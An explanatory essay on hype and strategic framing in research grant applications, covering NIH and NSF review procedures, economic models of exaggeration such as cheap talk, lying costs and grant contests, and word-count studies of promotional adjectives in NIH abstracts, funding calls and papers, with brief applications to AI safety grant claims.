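# Hype and strategic framing in grant applications: what they show about funders and predict for AI safety grants

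## How grant applications are judged, and what their wording could reveal

A research grant is money that a government agency, charity or company gives researchers for a project they have proposed, normally without requiring repayment. Researchers apply by explaining what they want to find out, why it matters, how they would go about it and what it would cost. Most applications fail. The people who judge an application can't check the results of work that hasn't been done, so they depend heavily on the applicant's own account of it. Since the 1980s, applicants have used increasingly promotional language in these accounts. Linguists and other researchers now study the wording, partly to learn how it affects readers and partly because it may show what applicants think funders want.

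### The funders

Much of the evidence comes from one US agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH is the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world, with a budget of nearly $48 billion, according to its *Grants & Funding* page. It has 27 institutes and centers, many focused on particular diseases. It also keeps a public archive with abstracts (short summaries) of the projects it funds, which makes its applicants unusually easy to study.

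The US National Science Foundation (NSF) mainly supports basic research outside medicine. Its reviewers judge proposals on intellectual merit, meaning what a project could add to knowledge, and broader impacts, meaning its benefit to society. The National Science Board, which governs the NSF, judged both criteria appropriate in *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), but found that people still have trouble interpreting broader impacts and often see it as the less important of the two. Program directors, the NSF staff who run each funding program, are central to choosing proposals. In December 2025, the NSF lowered the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made review panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. These changes have probably increased program directors' influence.

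A private foundation differs from both agencies in where its money comes from. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, such a foundation typically has one major source of funds, usually a family or a company, and most exist mainly to make grants. A foundation can convene expert panels, as the NIH does, or leave the choice to a few staff members. An applicant who knows who those staff members are can tailor the application to them.

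### One application at the NIH

Suppose a university laboratory wants to test whether a protein in the blood gives early warning of kidney failure. It starts from a funding call, which is a funder's published invitation to apply and sets out aims and criteria. Some NIH calls specify a narrow problem, while broad ones, known as parent announcements, leave the topic largely to the applicant. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, reported that the agency had more than 800 active calls at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch, the NIH's deputy director for outside research, hoped that researchers would propose their best science "instead of tailoring ideas to fit narrowly defined announcements". The agency still signals what it wants, however. It now posts "Highlighted Topics", more than 30 of them by March 2026, and encourages researchers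 to pursue them through the broad calls.

Once the application arrives, NIH staff assign it to the institute whose field it fits and to a study section, a panel of scientists who review proposals in one area. According to the NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three panel members each write a critique and give scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Federal regulations prescribe five criteria, which reviewers scored separately until January 2025. For deadlines from January 25, 2025, the NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* keeps the five but sorts them into three groups.

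| Criterion | What reviewers judge | Group since 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Whether the project fills an important gap or solves a critical problem | Importance of the research | 1–9, jointly with innovation |
| Innovation | Whether new concepts or methods make the project more important | Importance of the research | 1–9, jointly with significance |
| Approach | Whether the methods are sound and the plan achievable | Rigor and feasibility | 1–9 |
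| Investigators | Whether the team has the right training and experience | Expertise and resources | None: adequate, or gaps explained |
| Environment | Whether the institution has what the project needs | Expertise and resources | None: adequate, or gaps explained |

Each reviewer also gives an overall impact score for the likelihood that the project will have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. Reviewers do not average their other scores to get it. Under NIH (2025) guidance, the overall score can be no better than the score for importance. If a reviewer gives the kidney project a 4 for importance, its overall score can be no better than 4 even if the methods are flawless, and poor methods can worsen it to a 6 or a 7. The agency reasons that doing a moderately important project well does not make it more important. The NIH's *Reviewer Guide* for panel meetings, dated January 2026,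 calls importance the "primary driver" of overall impact.

That arrangement gives applicants a strong reason to put effort into their claims of importance, which are harder for reviewers to check than a sample size. As one safeguard, the NIH tells reviewers to judge the importance of the proposed research, not that of the field or the disease. A laboratory testing whether this protein predicts kidney failure should therefore get no credit for describing how serious the disease is.

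Panels normally discuss only about the better half of their applications, based on preliminary scores. For the round that ends in January 2027, the agency has more than 35,000 applications under review, and the NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reduces the share discussed to between 30 and 35%. The middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still be funded. For each application discussed, the lead reviewer speaks for three or four minutes and the other two assigned reviewers speak more briefly. Then the whole panel votes, including members who wrote no critique, and anyone who wants to vote outside the range set by the assigned reviewers has to give a reason. The applicant's wording therefore mostly influences those three reviewers. Other members may know the project chiefly from what the three tell them, which probably leaves out most of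 the applicant's adjectives.

The final score is the panel's average, rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten. In an example from NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, an average of 1.34 becomes 13. Staff at the institute then weigh the scores and critiques against its priorities and draw up a funding plan. An advisory council of scientists and public representatives makes recommendations, and the institute's director decides what to fund.

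The score's influence at that stage has been changing. About half of the institutes used to set a payline, a cut-off score within which they funded most applications. The NIH (2025) stopped relying on paylines from January 2026 and told institutes to consider scores alongside priorities, budgets, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funding. In August 2026 it proposed withholding final scores from its program staff, who would see only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" or "not discussed". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen and that administrative priorities would gain influence. If the society is right, the laboratory would gain more than before from matching the institute's stated priorities and less from a slightly better score.

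NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) lists 62,592 applications for research project grants and 8,161 new or renewed awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.3% two years earlier. When so few applications succeed, a small advantage could matter a lot, so applicants have good reason to look for one in their wording, whether or not wording actually helps.

### Promotional language, strategic framing, spin and fraud

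Promotional language, or hype, means words that glamorize or exaggerate research and that a writer could remove, or replace with neutral ones, without changing the information. The remove-or-replace test comes from *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022), which applies it to adjectives in the abstracts of funded NIH projects. One of its examples is "There remains an imperative need for more advanced PACT breast imaging technologies." (PACT is a scanning method that combines laser light with ultrasound.) "Imperative" can be removed because it conveys how strongly the applicant feels, or wants to seem to feel, and gives a reviewer nothing to check.

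The test has to be applied to each word in its sentence, which makes promotional words hard to count. "Advanced" is also among the 139 adjectives that Millar and colleagues classed as promotional, yet in the PACT sentence it helps specify what is missing. They listed an adjective if they judged more than 30% of its uses to be promotional, so any count based on the list includes some uses that aren't. Other words on the list match the funder's criteria. The NIH scores innovation and overall impact, and the same study suggests that applicants may feel compelled to repeat the agency's terms. Someone who writes "innovative" may be boasting, or may only be showing a reviewer which part of the form the paragraph answers.

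Strategic framing is the choice of topic, emphasis or claims to match what the applicant thinks the funder wants, and it doesn't require promotional words. Diabetes is a common cause of kidney failure, so the laboratory with the blood protein could present the same experiments as kidney research in one application and as diabetes research in another. Both descriptions might be true. The framing becomes misleading if the laboratory promises work on diabetes that it does not intend to do, or claims that the test would help diabetic patients far more than its members believe it would. Searching for promotional adjectives would not detect the framing, whether or not it was misleading. To detect it, a researcher has to know something about what the applicant would have written for a different funder, which is one reason why there is much more data on hype.

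Spin is a term from medical publishing and concerns the reporting of results. Millar and colleagues take their definition from Boutron and Ravaud (2018), who define spin as reporting, deliberate or not, that fails to reflect faithfully "the nature and range of findings". For example, a trial report might leave out side effects or imply a benefit its statistics do not support. Millar and colleagues treat hype as one means of producing spin. Distinguishing the two is useful in grant applications because a critic can compare a trial report with the trial's data, whereas most of an application describes work that has produced no data yet. Applicants can still spin the preliminary results that many of them include.

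In its *SRF Core Training Slides*, the NIH tells reviewers to contact the official in charge of the panel privately if they suspect research misconduct, which it defines as fabricating data, falsifying data or plagiarism. It has no such procedure for hype, such as calling a project "revolutionary". A reviewer who finds the word absurd can say so in the critique and give a worse score.

### Belief, payoff and deception

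People who worry about hype in grant applications often conflate three questions: whether applicants believe exaggeration improves their chances of funding, whether it does, and whether it misleads readers. These questions can have any combination of answers.

The head of the kidney laboratory might describe the blood test as "revolutionary" in the firm belief that reviewers like such words. If the reviewers skip the adjective and score the study design, the word neither helps the application nor misleads anyone. Or the head might use the word out of habit, expecting nothing from it. A reviewer who knows that the test is a modest advance might then choose this application over an equally good one because the applicant sounds more committed. The word would have helped, although the applicant didn't expect it to and the reviewer wasn't wrong about the test. The habitual "revolutionary" could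 also convince a reviewer that the test is newer than it is, and the reviewer might then mark the project down for feasibility, doubting that anything so new can work within five years.

A funder creates an incentive whenever its choices make one kind of claim more likely to win money than another. The wording of applications is much better evidence of what applicants believe funders reward than of what funders actually reward, and those beliefs may be wrong. Applicants have little chance to correct them because they almost never see a panel judge the same project in two wordings, and at a success rate of 13% most of them learn mainly that they lost. Millar and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show whether hype influences reviewers, since they had no access to rejected applications.

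Wording is not perfect evidence about belief either. When people overuse a strong word, it can weaken, which linguists call semantic bleaching. Millar and colleagues think this may be happening to "novel", which appeared in 36% of the NIH abstracts from 2020. An applicant who uses "novel" to mean just "new" is not trying to gain anything by it.

The same distinctions matter for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, because grants pay for much of its work and people disagree about what its funders reward. Some suspect that funders reward alarm, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer applicants who call it near and likely. Others suspect that they reward moderation, and that applicants with severe worries tone them down to look credible. The question is difficult partly because an application can exaggerate two kinds of claim. A risk claim is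 about how likely, near or severe the harm from AI is, and an impact claim is about what the project would achieve, such as how much it would reduce that risk. An applicant could describe the danger exactly as they see it and still promise far too much about reducing it. NIH reviewers have to make a similar distinction when they judge the project and not the disease. Whether AI safety funders do so depends on how each of them chooses what to fund.

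## What theory says about when applicants exaggerate

Applicants know things about their projects that reviewers don't, and they usually want the grant even if a rival has a better project. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s, mostly with other cases in mind, such as analysts who recommend shares to investors. In their models, a sender who knows the truth makes a claim, and a receiver hears it and decides what to do. How much exaggeration economists predict depends largely on how much they assume a false claim would hurt the sender.

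### When claims cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, assumed that a false claim carries no penalty, which economists call cheap talk. They proved that the sender, here the applicant, then in effect reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. If reviewers believed exact figures, applicants would inflate theirs, so reviewers would stop believing them. A rough category can stay believable as long as an applicant on its boundary gains nothing by switching to the next one.

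Suppose importance runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each applicant wants the reviewer to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Applicants can then credibly report at most two categories, below 0.3 and above 0.3, and the reviewer assumes the midpoint of the named category, 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants the reviewer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so this applicant has no reason to prefer either label. If applicants want an overestimate of 0.25 or more, the reviewer learns nothing from the claim.

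Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. A sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything they know, while a sender whose interests are directly opposed reveals nothing. Applicants and reviewers both want good science, but an applicant who wants the grant whatever the proposal's merits is closer to the second extreme. Reviewers facing such applicants should ignore claims of importance that any applicant could make and judge what they can check.

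Cheap talk theory explains why reviewers might ignore hype but not why applicants write it. If using a stronger word has no direct penalty and words get their meaning only from how people use them, "useful" could mark the best projects as well as "revolutionary" does, and applicants have no reason to prefer the stronger word.

### When exaggeration has a price

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) added a cost of lying that grows with the size of the lie. This cost might come from legal penalties, the work of fabricating support or a dislike of lying. A grant applicant might also fear annoying a reviewer who knows the field. With such a cost, the model predicts inflated language even when the receiver sees through it.

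A simplified, invented example shows how this works. An applicant's project has true importance q, and the applicant claims m. The applicant gains w for each point of importance the reviewer perceives and loses (k/2)(m − q)² for exaggerating, so doubling the exaggeration quadruples the loss. The applicant exaggerates until the marginal loss, k(m − q) per point, equals w, which happens when m = q + w/k. If w and k are the same for everyone, every applicant adds w/k, and a reviewer who expects this discounts each claim by subtracting w/k.

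Let w = 2 and k = 1. An applicant with a project of importance 5 claims 7, and the reviewer subtracts 2 and reads the claim as 5. The applicant gains 10 from that reading and loses 2 by exaggerating, which leaves 8. If the same applicant claimed 5, the reviewer would still subtract 2 and read it as 3, and the applicant would end up with 6. If the applicant claimed 8, the reviewer would read it as 6, but the applicant would lose more by exaggerating and end up with 7.5. Nobody is deceived, but an applicant who stopped exaggerating alone would do worse. If all applicants stopped and the reviewer knew it, this applicant would get 10.

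Inflation in this example can grow because rewards rise or because exaggeration gets cheaper.

| Case | Reward per point (w) | Cost of exaggerating (k) | Points everyone adds (w/k) | Cost to each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward doubles | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Exaggerating costs half as much | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who reads only the applications can't tell the last two rows apart. Claims could therefore become more inflated even if the funder hasn't changed what it rewards, for instance because AI writing tools have made confident prose easier to produce.

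In Kartik and colleagues' closest example, the scale of importance starts at zero and has no maximum. The applicant with the least important project tells the truth, and inflation rises with importance toward a limit of b/k, where b is how far above the truth the applicant wants the funder's belief to be. This limit has the same form as w/k, so the constant w/k is a fair approximation for all but the weakest projects.

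### Where discounting fails

Real scales do have a top. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that with a ceiling, reviewers can no longer recover the truth about every applicant. Each applicant has to exaggerate to stay ahead of weaker ones, until there is nothing higher to claim. Weaker applicants then make inflated claims that reviewers can still tell apart, while the strongest crowd together at the top. In Kartik's main example, if b and k are equal, reviewers can distinguish applicants in at most the bottom 37% of the scale. If k is ten times b, the figure is about 90%. When exaggerating is easier, applicants therefore inflate their claims more and reviewers learn less. The popularity of "novel" in NIH abstracts might reflect this crowding, although semantic bleaching would look much the same.

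Some readers may also be credulous. Kartik and colleagues considered a sender who addresses a mixed audience, cares about its average response and can lie without penalty. A review panel that averages its scores is a similar audience. Suppose an applicant wants the panel's average estimate to be one point above the truth. If half the panel takes claims at face value, the applicant adds two points. If only a fifth does, the applicant adds five, because only the credulous reviewers raise the average. Making panels more skeptical could thus increase inflation, at least until the penalty for lying stops it. In a related version with a single receiver, it is enough for the sender to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver is credulous. Applicants could therefore keep exaggerating even if no reviewer has ever been fooled.

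Discounting is also unfair when some applicants are more scrupulous than others. In the earlier example with w = 2, suppose half the applicants have k = 1 and add two points, while the more scrupulous half have k = 2 and add one. A reviewer who can't tell them apart might subtract the average, 1.5, from every score. The more scrupulous applicants then look half a point worse than they are, and the others look half a point better. When many projects are about equally good, half a point could decide who wins.

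All of this assumes that applicants know how important their own work is, but often they don't. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) point out that cheap-talk models leave out the person who speaks without knowing or caring what is true, and they model a sender who is no better informed than the receiver. A reviewer can't work out how important such an applicant's work is by discounting the claim for exaggeration, because the applicant made it without knowing.

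### The arms race for a fixed number of grants

So far each claim has earned its reward separately, but applicants also compete for a limited number of grants. Gross and Bergstrom (2018) modeled that competition in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, every researcher has a project of some scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time away from research, and good ideas are easier to write up well than poor ones. The funder sees only the proposals and funds the top share. Winners gain the scientific value of the project and possibly a private reward, such as a promotion.

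The logic is clearest if reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Researchers whose projects exceed a cut-off value then all write equally strong proposals and win, and the others don't apply. The winning proposals are just strong enough that nobody below the cut-off wants to match them. At that strength, the winner with the least valuable project loses research worth as much to them as the grant. If the funder supports a smaller share of researchers, both the cut-off and the strength a proposal needs rise.

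Now suppose universities start to promote people for winning grants. This sets off an arms race in which every competitor works harder on proposals and nobody can safely stop, but the ranking stays the same, so the funder gets the same projects as before. Gross and Bergstrom calculated, with illustrative numbers rather than data, that private rewards could even make a grant program a net loss for science when few applications succeed. They also pointed to Australia's main medical research funder, which halved the length of its application in 2014. Researchers then spent more time on it. That fits a contest in which the prize determines the effort, although they call it an anecdote.

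Proposal strength in the model covers more than exaggeration, since a researcher can also strengthen a proposal with a better experiment. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) therefore argues that competition need not be wasteful. In a survey of 2,640 US professors, who expected to spend about seven hours a week seeking funds, those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research once Myers accounted for the money they expected to win. However, the answers are forecasts, and only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey. The argument is also weaker for hype than for grant writing in general, because planning an experiment for a proposal may improve the research in a way that replacing "useful" with "transformative" does not.

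Theory doesn't clearly predict that hype increases whenever success rates fall. Gross and Bergstrom found that if panels struggle to tell strong proposals apart, the best researchers gain little from polishing theirs further, and some may put in less effort as grants become scarcer. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review, describes low success rates as part of a strong incentive to cut corners, but warns that almost all the evidence on such misconduct comes from surveys of convenience samples.

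*Competing for Capital* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2017) models competitors for finance who choose in advance how strictly an auditor will check their reports. A lax auditor lets a competitor report success more often, but makes each report less believable. Surprisingly, all the competitors choose to report truthfully when money is very scarce, and exaggeration appears only when there is more of it. The result may not apply to grant applicants, who rarely have an auditor who can vouch for the importance of their work. Still, the recent fall in the NIH's success rate does not by itself imply more hype.

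The same model suggests that a funder might gain by tolerating exaggeration. In its simplest example, two competitors decide how much visible effort to put into their projects. If their reports are always accurate, each puts in half the maximum effort, and the funder finds a good project three times out of four. If the reports are uninformative, a competitor can win only by visibly putting in more effort than the rival, so both put in the maximum and the funder is certain to get a good project. For grants, the visible effort might be a pilot study. The argument holds only if reviewers can see real effort and that effort improves the project.

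### What a funder could do about it

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews models relevant to science funding, though economists built many of them for other purposes. Most of the remedies for exaggeration give applicants either more to lose or less to gain from it.

In one design, applicants rate their own merit. If nobody claims to be above a threshold the funder has announced, the funder picks a winner at random. Otherwise it checks the highest claim and funds that applicant if the claim is true. Applicants have no reason to lie, because a false claim high enough to matter would be found out. In another design, the winner is judged after the project and penalized for a false claim, for example by being barred from later competitions. Both designs depend on someone eventually establishing the truth. A funder can count publications, but it may wait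 decades to learn whether a project was important, and it may never learn how much a project reduced the risk of an event that didn't happen.

Lotteries make exaggeration less worthwhile, because a better-looking proposal only improves the applicant's chance of funding. But the model that Adda and Ottaviani developed in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* implies that random choice also attracts weaker applicants. Carnehl and colleagues describe models in which the funder does better by expecting some embellishment than by preventing it. People with better ideas find it easier to write an impressive proposal, so the funder can learn something about the idea even from an embellished one.

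### When the funder prefers a particular answer

In the models so far, a higher claim is always more attractive if the funder believes it. But for some claims, a funder may find high figures as off-putting as low ones. Suppose a foundation funds research on engineered pandemics and asks applicants how likely a catastrophe is this century. Its staff think 20% sounds serious but not alarmist. They take each claim at face value and like it less the further it is from 20%.

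This second illustration also uses invented numbers. Suppose an applicant believes q and claims m. They lose (a/2)(m − t)² for missing the target t, where a is the strength of the funder's preference, and (k/2)(m − q)² for departing from their belief. The claim that minimizes the total loss is (a·t + k·q)/(a + k), an average of the target and the belief, weighted by a and k. If a = k, this is halfway between the two, so with t = 20%, an applicant who believes 5% claims 12.5%, and one who believes 80% claims 50%.

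One applicant exaggerates the danger and the other plays it down, so the 75-point gap between their beliefs shrinks to 37.5 points between their claims. If the funder's preference were three times as strong, they would claim 16.25% and 35%. The incentive moves claims closer together without necessarily raising their average. If applicants' beliefs happen to average 20%, their claims will too. Someone checking that average for alarmism would find none, and the only trace of the incentive would be that claims differed less than beliefs. The same arithmetic would apply to claims about AI risk if the funder had such a target.

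A reader who discounts claims changes the result, and one who assumes that every applicant inflates makes it worse. Subtracting ten points from each claim would turn the 50% into 40%, further from the applicant's actual belief of 80%. To undo the bunching, the reader has to move claims away from the target. When a = k, doubling each claim's distance from 20% turns 12.5% back into 5% and 50% back into 80%.

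Applicants who knew that the reader stretched claims in this way would shade them more, because each point of shading would move the reader's estimate by more than a point. Suppose that k is four times a. An applicant who believes 80% claims 68% to a trusting reader but 50% to one who decodes claims correctly, and the second reader still infers 80%. If k is any lower, no steady rule of this kind lets the reader recover every belief. Applicants near the target would give the same answer, and the reader could not tell them apart. Kartik describes a related model by Bernheim and Severinov, in which people imitate the center and readers can recover every belief if people lose enough by misrepresenting it.

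Applicants can bunch without calculating where to aim. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's essay on research funding, describes how successful proposals become templates and how applicants learn to present uncertainty conservatively and align with current priorities. An applicant who copies last year's winning proposal ends up near the funder's target without knowing it exists. The essay relies on the practitioner's own observations and does not measure how often this happens.

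### Telling the explanations apart

Applications might become more promotional for several of the reasons in these models, or for reasons unrelated to exaggeration. Funders might be choosing bolder projects, which strong words describe accurately, or English in general might be becoming more promotional. Several of these causes could operate at once. Each would make promotional words more common in funded applications, so other observations are needed to tell them apart.

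| Explanation | What would be happening | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by reviewers | Promotional wording wins grants that equally good, plainer applications lose | Reviewers score the same project higher in promotional wording, and curbing hype for everyone changes which projects win |
| Arms race with no net gain | Applicants inflate because their rivals do, and reviewers discount it | An applicant who alone turns plain loses points, but curbing hype for everyone leaves the winners unchanged |
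| Imitation of funding calls | Applicants repeat the funder's own vocabulary | Words appear in a call first and then in applications to that call, but not in the same researchers' applications elsewhere |
| Selection of bolder projects | Funders choose more ambitious work, and the words fit it | Experts who see only the plans, in neutral wording, also rate the newly funded projects as bolder |
| General drift of language | Strong words become more common everywhere and lose force | The same words spread equally fast in comparable writing that does not compete for money |
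| Cheaper writing | Promotional prose takes less effort to produce | Hype jumps when a new writing aid arrives, mainly among the people who use it, while rewards and criteria stay the same |

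## Word counts in funded applications, funding calls and papers

Word counts can help test two of these explanations, the imitation of funding calls and general changes in language. The largest counts come from Millar and colleagues, who counted the same list of adjectives in NIH abstracts, NIH calls and papers from NIH projects.

### Promotional adjectives in NIH abstracts

The researchers began with about 2.17 million records in the NIH's archive of funded projects. Removing duplicates and records without abstracts left 901,717 abstracts from 1985 to 2020, containing 355.8 million words. They counted only adjectives, because writers express judgments mostly through adjectives and software can identify adjectives reliably.

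To build the list, they compared how often each adjective appeared in 1985 and in 2020, and found 1,888 with a statistically significant change. A linguist and a biomedical researcher removed the technical terms and names. Working independently, the two then read each remaining adjective in sentences from 2020, often hundreds per word, and applied the remove-or-replace test with its 30% threshold. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement). They settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 139 words, in eight groups.

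| Group | Number of words | Examples | What the words promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 20 | critical, key, urgent | The need for the research |
| Novelty | 11 | novel, innovative, revolutionary | Its originality |
| Rigor | 15 | robust, rigorous, scientific | The quality of its methods |
| Scale | 28 | comprehensive, diverse, vast | Its size, breadth or rank |
| Utility | 26 | impactful, scalable, transformative | The usefulness of its methods or results |
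| Quality | 19 | talented, renowned, stellar | The researchers and their institution |
| Attitude | 10 | exciting, remarkable, incredible | The applicant's own reaction |
| Problem | 10 | dire, alarming, unmet | The gravity of the problem |

Of the 139 words, 130 became more common and nine less common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. "Novel" gained the most, with 1,054 more uses per million words, followed by "critical" and "key". Adjectives made up about 10.4% of all words in both years, so applicants were using promotional adjectives in place of other ones.

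In the study, the 130 words that became more common increased by an average of 1,378%. This average is easy to misread because it gives a rare word as much weight as a common one. "Sustainable" occurred once in 1985, so its later growth comes to 25,157%. It and five other words that started at or near zero ("actionable", "scalable", "transformative", "transdisciplinary" and "impactful") account for more than 40% of the average.

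The total frequency of promotional words grew far less. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) put it at about 6,000 per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, roughly double. In an abstract of 395 words, the average length over the whole period, that is an increase from about two promotional words to about five.

Even specialists have confused the two figures. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), Qiu, Peng and colleagues describe an increase of over 1,300% in promotional words per million, although four of the five researchers had given the correct totals six months earlier. If the total had grown that much, promotional words would have made up about four-fifths of all adjectives in 2020.

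Millar and colleagues' word list probably exaggerates even the doubling. It includes only words whose frequency changed. "Excellent", which they use as an example of hype, isn't on it, presumably because applicants wrote it about as often in 2020 as in 1985. Leaving out steady words lowers the starting total, which makes the percentage growth look larger. The two coders also read sentences from 2020, so they could easily have missed words that sounded promotional in 1985 but have since gone out of fashion.

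The "problem" group comes closest to the language of risk. Its ten words are "alarming", "daunting", "desperate", "devastating", "dire", "dismal", "elusive", "stark", "unanswered" and "unmet". Use of these words grew less than use of the novelty group (1,790 more uses per million words) or the importance group (1,342 more). "Elusive", "unanswered" and "unmet" usually mean that knowledge or a treatment is missing, and need not imply danger. One applicant wrote of a "dire need" for ways to help people keep weight off, which makes the problem sound more serious but gives a reviewer no number to check. An applicant could also predict a million deaths by 2040 without using any of the ten words. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how applicants describe risk.

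These abstracts all come from winning applications, which limits what they can show. If half of all applicants had always called their work "novel" and panels began to favor those applicants, the word would become more common in the archive even though no applicant had changed how they write. The counts alone can't show whether the panels' preferences or the applicants' writing changed. They also can't show whether hype helped anyone win, whether the projects deserved the words, or whether the applicants believed them.

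An abstract is also a small, public part of an application. Peng and colleagues found about one promotional word per hundred in the full text of applications to the NIH, the NSF and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. These words were more common in the first and last 500 words of a proposal. The NIH abstracts from 2020 had 1.3 per hundred, so abstracts may be somewhat more promotional than full proposals.

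### How many of the counted words are hype

Word counts don't distinguish neutral uses of a word, such as "a novel gene", from promotional ones, such as "a truly novel vision". Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, tested how much this matters for the 11 novelty words. They drew 50 sentences for each word from recent NIH abstracts, and three researchers judged whether the word was promotional in each sentence. Under their guidelines, a word was hype if it was extreme in itself, added little to the sentence, came with an amplifier such as "truly", or appeared beside other promotional words.

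| Word | Share of uses judged to be hype |
|---|---|
| revolutionary, groundbreaking, unparalleled, unprecedented | 100% |
| innovative | 82% |
| creative, unique | 68% |
| latest | 59% |
| emerging | 48% |
| novel | 36% |
| first | 34% |

"Novel", the most common word, is thus among the least reliable signs of hype. If the 36% applies to all its uses, only about 380 of the 1,054 uses per million it gained were hype. The 100% figures are less informative than they look, because the guidelines treated those four words as hype almost automatically. As Batalo and colleagues point out, penicillin really was revolutionary, and a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell when such a word is justified.

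The three researchers also disagreed at first on 119 of the 550 sentences. They resolved most of these by discussion and dropped 13 sentences. A fourth researcher, who had only a general definition of hype, matched the agreed answers 82% of the time on a test set of about 108 sentences. Answering "hype" every time would have scored 73%. The best program, a small language model, scored 86%, or about four more sentences correct than the fourth researcher, but it had been trained on the three researchers' answers for the other sentences.

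Errors of this kind distort estimates of how fast hype grew less than estimates of how much hype there was. If 36% of uses of "novel" were hype in both 1985 and 2020, hype grew at the same rate as use of the word. But if "novel" has been losing its force, the share may have been higher in 1985, and hype would then have grown more slowly than use of the word. Neither study measured the share in 1985.

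The 139 words also probably don't measure a single habit. Peng and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the items on a list vary together, and got between 0.53 and 0.63 for the three funders. They consider that acceptable, although researchers often look for at least 0.7. For a list this long, it implies an average correlation of about 0.01 between two words. This is partly because most of the words are rare, but someone who writes "robust" is apparently not much more likely than anyone else to write "alarming".

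### Funding calls

Readers of the earlier 2022 study asked whether the NIH was partly responsible for the hype. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, then searched 16,495 NIH funding calls for the same words and found all but one. The frequency of these words rose by 41%, from 7,737 per million words in 1992 to 10,914 in 2020.

Some of that increase is probably not hype. "Key" and "senior" account for almost half of it, and NIH forms use the phrase "senior/key" for a project's main staff. Millar and colleagues say that "key", "scalable" and "successful" may be neutral in a call. For example, a funder can use "scalable" to state a requirement for a method.

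For each word, they then correlated the percentage of calls containing it each year with its frequency in that year's funded abstracts. The correlation was statistically significant and stronger than 0.5 in absolute value for 55 of the 138 words, though it was negative for three of these. The closest matches included "impactful", "scalable", "sustainable" and "transformative", which all became popular quickly.

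A correlation within the same year (zero lag) can't show who copied whom. Any two series that rise steadily will correlate. Suppose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of calls contain "scalable" in five successive years, and applicants use it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times per 100,000 words. The correlation is 1. If the applicants had copied the calls a year late, their figures would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlation would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the NIH had copied the applicants, or if both had picked up the word from business magazines.

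A better test would compare year-to-year changes to see which series moves first. Matching each application with the call it answered would be better still, but Millar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this.

In some cases the direction of influence is still fairly clear. A 2020 NIH call asked applicants to explain how they would maintain "a trajectory of creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research", so anyone who answered in those terms was following instructions. But funded abstracts overtook the calls, with 13,000 promotional words per million against 10,914 in 2020, which would be surprising if applicants only repeated what they read. The comparison is rough because calls are long and contain a lot of administrative text.

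There is also little evidence in the calls that the NIH taught applicants to sound alarmed. Of the ten "problem" words, only "unmet" had similar enough trends in calls and applications to make the list of 55. "Urgent", from the importance group, also made the list. "Dire", "alarming" and "devastating" did not, although trends for such rare words are noisy.

### Papers and expressions of confidence

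*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) counted the same 139 words in the abstracts of 2,394,480 papers from NIH-funded projects. Of these words, 133 became more common between 1985 and 2020. The net increase was about 5,200 uses per million words, roughly three-quarters of the increase in grant abstracts. For 128 words, the trend in papers correlated significantly with the trend in applications. All the "problem" words except "desperate" and "stark" showed at least a moderate positive correlation.

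The researchers suggest that the hype in papers comes partly from the applications. Writing an application takes weeks, and a scientist whose description of a project won funding may well reuse it in the paper. This is plausible, but papers usually appear some years after the application, so reuse should produce a delay. The study again compared the same years and did not look for a delay. Scientists also have other reasons to promote a paper, since journals reject many of them.

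Some words were used differently in applications and papers. Use of "important" fell by 147 per million in applications but rose by 414 in papers, perhaps because applicants had already switched to "critical". "Significant" mostly means "important" in applications but usually refers to a statistical test in papers. A list of hype words made for one kind of text can therefore give misleading counts in another.

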